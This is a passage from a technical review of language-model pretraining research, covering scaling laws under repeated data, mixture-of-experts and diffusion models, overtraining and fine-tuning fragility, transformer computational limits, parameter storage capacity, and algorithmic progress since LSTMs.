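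The 2023 study had recommended the opposite, using extra compute mainly for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that the 2023 study had borrowed from DeepMind's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the study's own single-pass losses. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to those losses, the figure rose to 99%, and the 2023 data also supported using larger models.

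Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. It also raised the loss of models trained for only one pass, so it helps only when the data is repeated enough times. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises laws of this kind for keeping training settings fixed across model sizes, which worsens their recommendations.

### Model size and data per parameter

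Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the effective-data formula but let R* vary from model to model:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens and tuned both the learning rate and weight decay. For repeated passes, they estimated ρ at −0.42 and σ at −0.41. Repeated passes are therefore worth less in larger models and in models trained on more unique tokens per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the fit gives an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million.

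Qin and colleagues' law gives an R* of only 1.4 when extended to 8 billion parameters. Unlimited passes would then help as much as 2.4 passes over fresh text, compared with 16 under the 2023 law, but this is a long extrapolation. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the larger ones, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. They regard this as a successful transfer, but on a loss of 3 nats the error is 0.24 nats, about as large as many of the gains discussed here.

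The studies agree that larger models benefit from fewer repeats, but they disagree about the effect of more unique data per parameter. In Lovelace and colleagues' law, more unique data for the same model weakens the penalty for repetition and increases the best number of passes. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Data Is Scarce* that repeats stayed useful for longer when there was more unique text, but Qin's team found the reverse.

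Tuning may explain part of this. If weight decay is too low, overfitting is worst where data is scarcest, so extra unique text makes repeats look better. With well-tuned weight decay, more of the remaining effect may come from a model with plenty of data having less left to learn. Testing this would require well-tuned runs over a wide range of ratios of training tokens to parameters. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), which extends the 2023 law to a different architecture, covers 12.5 to 1,600 training tokens per parameter.

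### Sparse, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Wu and colleagues studied a method that keeps a fixed share of a model's parameters at zero throughout training. At intervals it sets the smallest active parameters to zero and reactivates others at random, so training updates more parameters in total than are active at any one time. Across 500 runs of up to 16 passes over the data, R* rose from 4.4 in dense models to about 6.9 when half the parameters were zero. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10^20 operations, the best dense model had 2 billion parameters and made 8 passes, while the best half-sparse model had 1 billion nonzero parameters and made 12. The operation counts leave out operations on zeros, which current hardware often can't skip, so the comparison favours the sparse model.

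Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, and they do worse with repeated data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters and were trained on the same total number of tokens. The mixture-of-experts models were better on fresh data. Repetition began to hurt their performance at 4 passes, compared with 8 for the dense models, and at 32 passes they performed worse than the dense models.

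The damage depended on total rather than active parameters. Jha and colleagues also found that the router settles early in training, so each expert keeps training on mostly the same small part of the data. Strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, put the mixture-of-experts models ahead again even at 64 passes. No method fully matched training on the same amount of fresh text.

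The largest reported difference in how much models gain from repeated data is between autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, and diffusion models. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. It estimated R* at about 31 for the autoregressive models and 494 for the diffusion models. With 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

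The autoregressive baseline is the weak point. Every run used the same settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, which is probably much too low for so many passes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the regularised recipe's asymptote was 0.32 nats below the best standard result, twice the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models here, though the two studies used different data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The diffusion models weren't tuned either; they used settings from earlier work on autoregressive models. The experiment convincingly shows that diffusion models overfit later under these settings, but a well-tuned autoregressive model might still win.

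The difference may arise because random masking gives a diffusion model a new prediction task on each pass over a text, while an ordinary autoregressive model repeats the same left-to-right task. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on 16 different token orders, its loss came close to that of the diffusion models.

The table applies the effective-data formula to each estimate of R*. The values of single passes are fractions of a fresh pass.

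| Model | Study | R* | 4th pass | 20th pass | Limit, in multiples of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 15 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 16 |
| Autoregressive | Prabhudesai and colleagues | 31 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 32 |
| Autoregressive, dense | Wu and colleagues | 4.4 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 5.4 |
| Autoregressive, half the parameters at zero | Wu and colleagues | 6.9 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 7.9 |
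| Autoregressive, 600 million parameters, 20 unique tokens per parameter | Qin and colleagues | 4.0 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| Masked diffusion | Prabhudesai and colleagues | 494 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 495 |

Even for ordinary dense models, estimates of R* differ by a factor of about eight, so R* can't depend on the text alone. A developer would need to estimate it for their own model and training recipe, and four passes is only a reasonable first guess.

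### How much text there is

The most recent figure for a large collection of web text comes from Jha and colleagues, who put the unfiltered DCLM pool at 280 trillion tokens. Strict quality filtering keeps 2.4% of it, or about 6.7 trillion. These figures cover one collection, not all public text, but they show how much the supply depends on the quality standard. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than five times the filtered amount, though its data includes many languages and machine-written text.

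The supply of text also grows slowly. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that developers may exhaust public human-written text by 2028.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, this shortage makes little difference to the loss. Under the 2023 law, unlimited passes over 6.7 trillion tokens would help as much as 107 trillion fresh tokens. Qin's law, extrapolated to this size, gives less than 9 trillion. With the 2024 Chinchilla constants, even 107 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.03 nats, because the model is already close to the lowest loss it can reach at its size. The shortage matters much more for large models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 335 billion parameters would use up the whole filtered pool in one pass.

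Developers can get more training data by filtering text less strictly. In Jha and colleagues' small-scale tests, one pass over unfiltered text worked better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and they expect something in between to work better still. Developers can also add code. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that Python code could replace up to half of a model's training text without lowering its average score on natural-language tasks.

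### Rewritten and synthetic text

A language model can also rewrite existing documents, for example as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which this sped up pretraining, one by about 3 times and the other by 5 to 10 times with a mixture that was roughly 30% rewritten text. A model that reaches a given loss sooner doesn't necessarily reach a lower loss in the end. Qin and colleagues' own experiments address whether rewriting also lowers the final loss.

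They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write up to 16 versions of each document, then compared training on these with repeating the originals. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, rewriting had the higher limit for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition did for models above about 190 million. They conclude by extrapolation that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. This seems premature, since the evidence comes from much smaller models and a single, fairly weak rewriting model. A stronger rewriter might add useful knowledge from its own training data. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for rewriting.

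Synthetic text can help even when it brings in no outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, then used it as a teacher to generate new text. They trained a fresh model of the same size and design on a mix of the real and generated text. The new model clearly outperformed the teacher and roughly matched the loss of 3.43 that the regularised recipe approaches only with unlimited parameters. One explanation they offer is that this training works like a hidden ensemble, combining what the teacher learned with what the new model learns from its own random starting point. Including the real text was essential, because other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text.

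## What very long training runs show

Developers already train small models far past the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* surveys 257 base models whose developers published both the model size and the number of training tokens. The median dense model below 1 billion parameters was trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The median was 1,040 for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for models of 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. The survey omits models whose developers keep these numbers secret, so it covers few of the leading commercial models.

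These long runs make sense only if the extra text still helps. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it said that the 8-billion-parameter model was still improving after 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. A developer's statement about its own model is weak evidence, but small controlled runs support it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports that an ordinary transformer with 134 million parameters had a validation loss of 2.389 after 400 tokens per parameter, 2.361 after 800 and 2.340 after 1,600. The paper's ratios exclude parameters in the embedding layers, which convert tokens into vectors and back. The text after the first 400 tokens per parameter was repeated, so new text would probably have lowered the loss further.

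A scaling law fitted to the same experiments gives a rough estimate of what happens later in training. For a model with 271 million parameters trained only on fresh text, it predicts a loss of 2.149 at 4,000 tokens per parameter and 2.134 at 16,000, with a floor near 2.12. Quadrupling the training tokens would thus lower the loss by about 0.014 nats. A typical model below 1 billion parameters is probably still improving when its developers stop training it, but very slowly.

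### Where benchmark scores flatten

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that benchmark scores level off much earlier. They trained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. Every model had its own complete run, with the learning rate fully lowered by the end, so unfinished schedules can't explain the results. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion. Doubling the data to 160 billion tokens added less than a point. Qi and colleagues put saturation at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, around a tenth of the survey's median for models of this size.

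The loss was probably still falling. With the 2024 constants, the Chinchilla law predicts a drop of 0.14 nats between 20 billion and 80 billion tokens, and another 0.05 between 80 billion and 160 billion. By these estimates, accuracy rose by about 4 points per 0.1 nats over the first interval and by at most about 2 points per 0.1 nats over the second. The estimates are rough because the constants were fitted to models trained on different text.

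Accuracy can flatten first because it only records whether the model ranks the right option highest. If the probability of the right option rises from 60% to 80%, the loss on that answer falls by 0.29 nats and the accuracy stays the same. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, model the relationship with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = M/(1 + exp(s × (L − m)))

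M is the highest accuracy on the curve, m is the loss at which accuracy is half of M, and s sets the steepness. If M is 60%, m is 2.5 and s is 4, lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.4 adds 5.9 percentage points, but lowering it from 1.8 to 1.7 adds only 1.1.

The number of bits per byte that a model needs to encode the correct answers is a smoother measure of benchmark performance. For the 134-million-parameter transformer, that number fell by 0.013 between 400 and 800 tokens per parameter and by 0.014 between 800 and 1,600. The model was still improving on these tasks at ten times the token-to-parameter ratio where Qi and colleagues saw accuracy level off.

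For the maths tests, they gave the 1-billion-parameter models the same further training on mathematical text, fine-tuned them, and took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Accuracy rose from 8% for the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion. These scores are far below the test's maximum, so the S-shaped curve doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The model may have had little more to learn about mathematics from general web pages. With 160 billion pretraining tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.4% and the 1-billion one 14.2%. The larger model had been slightly behind at 80 billion tokens, so it needed enough text before its extra parameters helped.

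### Redundant text

Extra tokens may also add little because they resemble text the model has already seen. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters and found that loss often fell more slowly than expected from early training. They attribute this to redundant data and to training on too many tokens for the model's size.

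Researchers measured redundancy by grouping similar documents into clusters and calculating a density for the whole dataset. The density is high when documents within each cluster are close together and the clusters are close to each other. Models with 100 million and 800 million parameters gained less from additional data when the dataset was dense. Redundant text seems to have much the same effect as repeated text, even if no document appears twice.

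The other cause they give, too many tokens, is partly the diminishing return that the ordinary scaling law already predicts. Their measurements also show no point where improvement suddenly stops. They fitted loss as a power of compute at different ratios of tokens to parameters. The exponent shrank as the ratio rose to about 50, then stayed near 0.052 up to a ratio of 1,700. With that exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.5%. As in Gadre and colleagues' similar result, model size grows with the amount of data, so the fits don't show how low the loss of any one model can go.

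Chen and colleagues rule out batch size and learning rate as causes, because poor values hurt performance from the start instead of slowing improvement later. Their argument doesn't cover how the learning rate changes during training, which is important after pretraining ends.

### Harm that appears after fine-tuning

Training through a plateau wastes compute, but longer pretraining can also make the finished model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a set of assistant conversations. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

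Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on ARC, a school science test. Its scores were about the same as those of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the drop was small.

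Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. Fine-tuning moves the parameters by some amount, Δ. Near the end of pretraining the slope of the loss is small, so the damage depends mostly on how sharply the loss curves around the model's current parameters. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the approximation:

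rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × |Δ|² × κ

Here κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. If κ doubles, the same amount of fine-tuning does twice as much damage.

Springer and colleagues tested this by adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of 30-million-parameter models pretrained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. The same noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. At first, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so more pretraining still helps. Later, the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and perplexity measured after adding noise starts to rise. With larger noise, this rise starts after less pretraining.

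EvoLM offers some independent support. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its 1-billion-parameter model solved 64.9% of problems outside mathematics at least once in 16 attempts when pretrained on 160 billion tokens, but 62.6% when pretrained on 320 billion. Watts and colleagues also found that sensitivity grew in models with 20 million to 150 million parameters, although three of these researchers had worked on the original study.

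Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the main cause is the falling learning rate. In simple gradient descent, a learning rate η keeps the largest curvature near 2/η, because the training steps overshoot in sharper regions. Lowering η lets the model settle somewhere sharper. The later OLMo-1B checkpoints were trained on more tokens and also had lower learning rates, so comparing them with earlier checkpoints can't separate the two effects.

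Rofin and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity in public checkpoints from five models. The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 had held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. In both models, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. From exactly that point, SmolLM3's checkpoints also lost more of their earlier abilities when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

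Watts and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the length of the final learning-rate decay in 60-million-parameter models. Shorter decays caused less forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their 30-million-parameter models, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Longer runs that lower the rate to zero also spend more steps at low rates, so both explanations may be partly right.

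One way to reduce the damage is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to perform well even after a small parameter change chosen to raise the loss. When Watts and colleagues used it to pretrain a 60-million-parameter model, later fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They also applied it to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, which reduced forgetting by 31% when they fine-tuned the model on maths.

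The fine-tuning method also affects the results. In four models with 1 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning learning rates preserved more of the model's general abilities at the same training loss. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less harm in OLMo-1B when the switch to fine-tuning was gradual or when some pretraining text was kept in the training data. A poor result after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean the base model had stopped learning.

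### Small models that get worse during pretraining

Some models get worse before fine-tuning. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on text from the training collection rose late in training. On SciQ, a science test, the 160-million-parameter model scored 79.6% at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at the end of training. It was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Llama 3 8B, so the ratio alone can't explain the decline.

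Godey and colleagues traced the problem to the output layer. A language model summarises the preceding text as a list of d numbers, and the output layer turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every set of scores is therefore a combination of the same d patterns. A small model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but only a few hundred patterns.

The team tested how many patterns a model needs by training new output layers with a limited number of patterns on top of existing models. Perplexity became noticeably worse with fewer than about 1,000 patterns, regardless of model size. In the small Pythia models, a few patterns abruptly began to dominate the output layer at about the time the loss started to rise.

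Godey and Artzi (2026) have since revised this explanation in *Lost in Backpropagation*. They prove that even two patterns are enough, in principle, to give the most likely next token the right probability. The greater problem may be that the narrow output layer weakens the error signal that trains the rest of the network. This signal has one component for each token in the vocabulary and has to pass back through the output layer, which removed 95% to 99% of its magnitude in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

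They also trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the number of output patterns. The model with 4,096 patterns needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with 32 patterns reached after 11 billion. In another test, every text consisted of one repeated token. A transformer with 576 patterns could represent this language almost perfectly but failed to learn it when the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens.

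These experiments show that a narrow output layer can slow learning, but they don't explain why a model would get worse after 300 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter models saw fewer than 6 tokens per parameter, and the share of the signal lost in OLMo-2-1B hardly changed during training. Narrow models also don't always get worse late in training. The 134-million-parameter transformer in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* has only 768 patterns, yet its loss was still falling at 1,600 tokens per parameter. Its smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and carefully tuned training settings may have helped.

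### Training longer in order to sample more

Overtraining can be the best use of compute even when each further token adds little. Roberts and colleagues considered a developer who lets the finished model attempt each problem several times. The developer has one budget for training and another for producing answers:

6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ sampling budget

Here k is the number of attempts, and producing one token takes about 2N operations. Halving the model's size therefore doubles both the training tokens and the attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance over 10 attempts, while one that succeeds 20% of the time has only a 36% chance over two.

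The team fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was far above 20. It then compared models with equal budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% of the problems, while the best model from the conventional range had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. By the formulas above, the smaller model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts, and the larger one had 21 tokens per parameter and about two attempts.

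The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests, although on three of them both models scored below 2%. Fine-tuning lowered the best ratio somewhat, as Springer's results would suggest, but it stayed well above 20. On SciQ, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for the best conventional model.

Roberts and colleagues count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This suits tasks such as programming, where a test can identify a working answer, but the budget doesn't include checking the answers. The result is also about choosing between a smaller and a larger model, so it doesn't show that an existing small model can improve indefinitely.

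### Telling the causes apart

A developer who sees a flat training curve can test the possible causes by continuing training from the same checkpoint in different ways and measuring loss on the same validation text each time.

| Cause | Sign on the training curve | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | Loss barely falls while the rate is constant | Lower the rate, keeping the same kind of text | Loss drops quickly |
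| Redundant text | Loss stays nearly flat even after the rate falls | Switch to more varied text, with the same schedule and number of tokens | Loss falls further than in a copy that keeps the old text |
| Size-limited floor | Each doubling of data helps less, and neither change above makes much difference | Train a larger model on the same text | The larger model reaches a clearly lower loss |
| Fragility | None, since the base model may still be improving | Fine-tune several checkpoints, trying a range of learning rates for each | Later checkpoints give worse finished models |

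The first two tests need separate copies of the model. Marin 8B improved sharply in a later training phase, but that phase changed both the data and the learning rate, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A third copy, trained on the old text with the new learning-rate schedule, would separate their effects.

For an 8-billion-parameter model that has seen 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla fits predict that doubling the data will lower the loss by only 0.007 to 0.015 nats. Careful measurements could probably detect a gain of that size, since training the same 134-million-parameter model from different random starting points changed its loss by about 0.001. A few per cent more tokens would be far too little to tell whether the loss had reached a floor or was still falling slowly.

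A rising validation loss can indicate overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset reached its lowest validation loss at pass 16, and the loss then rose for the rest of the run. Fresh text would be the natural remedy. If the loss on the training text also rises, as it did in the small Pythia models, the output layer or the training settings are more likely causes.

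Fragility is the easiest problem to miss, because the pretraining curve can look normal throughout. The developer should fine-tune checkpoints from before and after the learning rate falls. If only the later ones perform worse after fine-tuning, a shorter decay may help. To test whether the number of tokens also matters, the developer needs separate pretraining runs of different lengths that all end at the same learning rate.

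## What an architecture can compute, store and learn efficiently

More varied text or a lower learning rate can get some stalled training runs improving again, but other limits come from the network's design. A transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token, and its parameters can store only a limited amount of information. A trained model can get around the first limit by writing out its reasoning, but storing more information generally requires more parameters. The design also determines how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss.

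### Serial work in a fixed number of layers

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each with a different ball under it, and a text lists a long series of swaps. A person can find the final order by keeping the arrangement in mind and updating it after each swap. Each update is easy but depends on the one before, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps in sequence.

A transformer processes all the tokens at once in each layer, then passes the results to the next layer. A model with 48 layers therefore has 48 rounds of processing before it answers, whether it has to track 10 swaps or 10,000. Longer texts and wider layers add computation to each round but don't add rounds. More layers would help, but their number is fixed once training begins.

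Instead of copying the person's method, the model could combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine neighbouring pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. Each round halves the length of the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If a round needed four layers, a 48-layer model could do 12 rounds, enough for 4,096 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so in any model with fixed depth this method fails once the list is long enough.

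Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this limit. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using threshold gates. Each gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are switched on is above or below some threshold. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Complexity theorists generally believe that tracking swaps of five objects is outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. Under similar conjectures, the limit also rules out solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a text fits an arbitrary grammar.

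The proof assumes that each number inside the network has limited precision. The number of bits in each may grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record the position of any token but too few to pack a long text into one number. Earlier proofs that transformers could run any program had assumed unlimited precision. The limit seems reasonable because real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, which is more restrictive on very long inputs.

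The result holds for every setting of the parameters, so no amount of data or post-training can remove the limit. However, it applies only to sufficiently long inputs and doesn't give a minimum length. It also rules out only exact solutions, so a model could still get most long lists of swaps right.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and update an internal state, which suits the cup problem. But these sequential updates make them slow to train on modern hardware. The transformer's parallel processing is a large part of why training at today's scale is practical.

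### Writing out the steps

The proof doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own output. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the answer. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Working out the next order then requires only the latest order and the next swap, which a few layers can handle.

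*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
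| Proportional to n | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, including tracking swaps of five objects |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the table again rely on standard conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that uses written steps to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. The transformer carries out one step of the machine with each token it writes, and uses attention to retrieve what the machine last stored at a given location. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² operations, so a short chain of reasoning can't replace a very long computation.

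The construction uses an idealised form of attention, in which each head gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest. It also slightly changes which tokens a position can attend to and how the layers normalise their inputs. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues that is closer to real models because it uses finite precision. They showed that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve serial problems by writing out its steps, when it would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

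These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Godey and Artzi's transformer, for example, failed to learn a simple language that it could represent almost perfectly. Rare errors also add up over a long chain. A model that updates the cups correctly 99.9% of the time, with no way to notice mistakes, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 swaps without an error.

Long chains can also take a lot of compute. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is enough in theory but probably impractical. Serial work is therefore limited per token, and the budget for generated tokens determines how much more of it a finished model can do. For example, raising Qwen3's thinking budget allows more serial work without changing any parameters.

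### How much the parameters can store

Writing out more steps can help a model use the information stored in its parameters, but it can't supply a fact that isn't there. Two sets of experiments give rough estimates of how much information the parameters can hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplaces, universities and employers. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained and how many a trained model had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

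Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much transformers can memorise by training them on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorisation. As the amount of data grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, these estimates give:

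- 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, of factual knowledge
- 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, of memorised strings

The parameters themselves take up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The estimates differ partly because the experiments measured different things. The biography figure includes only the facts, although the model also had to learn how the sentences were written. The random strings had no sentence structure to learn, and the model only had to predict them in the order it had seen them.

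Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the training data. At a loss of about 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, 15 trillion tokens contain about 43 trillion bits that the model fails to predict. Its entire memory could hold less than 0.1% of that, or about 10 billion tokens' worth. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore can't store most of its training text word for word and has to rely mainly on patterns that apply to many texts.

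These limits affect factual knowledge more directly than reasoning. The biography experiments suggest that repeating a rare fact in training can help the model learn it. Once the model's capacity is full, however, it can learn new facts only by losing other information. Neither experiment shows how much of a released 8-billion-parameter model's capacity is already in use, and real facts overlap in ways that random ones don't. Still, limited capacity is one reason to expect that training a model longer will improve its obscure knowledge less than making it larger would.

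### Whether a new design changes the slope

Designs also differ in how much compute they need to reach a given loss. For models that split their compute well between size and data, the loss above the irreducible loss E roughly follows a power of compute:

L − E = A × C^(−a)

A better design can lower A, which shifts the whole curve down, so the new design needs the same fraction of the old design's compute at every scale. A higher a makes the loss fall faster, so that fraction shrinks as compute grows, and the compute-equivalent gain depends on the scale at which we measure it. A design that saves a third of the compute in a small test might save 90% in a large run, or still only a third.

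In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which of these patterns fits the history of language models. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a design at a time. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
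|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| Normalising before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation) | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |
| The AdamW training method instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |

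Together, these gains amount to less than their product. The team built a "retro" transformer by undoing four changes made since the original 2017 design: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient according to the fitted curves and 2.7 times according to individual training curves, so the combined gain is rather uncertain. Removing one part from a modern design may hurt more than adding it originally helped, because the other parts have since been chosen to work with it.

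### LSTMs and transformers

The larger difference is between transformers and the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 before fitting a curve to the best results.

| Architecture | a | A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

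The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gap grows because the transformer's loss above 1.9 falls faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

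The two transformers have almost the same slope. If their small difference in a were real and continued over another six orders of magnitude of compute, it would increase the modern transformer's advantage by a factor of less than two. The changes since 2017 therefore seem mainly to shift the curve, while replacing the LSTM changed its slope. The team also found little difference in slope between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent.

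Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit grows with compute, a new rule for dividing that compute between model size and training data. The 2020 scaling-law study had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study later recommended increasing size and data together. Switching to the Chinchilla rule doesn't require changing the model's architecture.

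The team then extended its results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Relative to the LSTM, the estimated gains were:

- 352 times from the move to transformers trained with the 2020 rule
- 3.7 times from the move to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 times from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale, including a literature estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models

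Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The move to transformers accounts for 72% and the new scaling rule for most of the rest. At 10^16 operations, the total gain since the LSTM may be only about 20-fold, so a small laboratory would have benefited much less from the same innovations.

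### How far the result can be trusted

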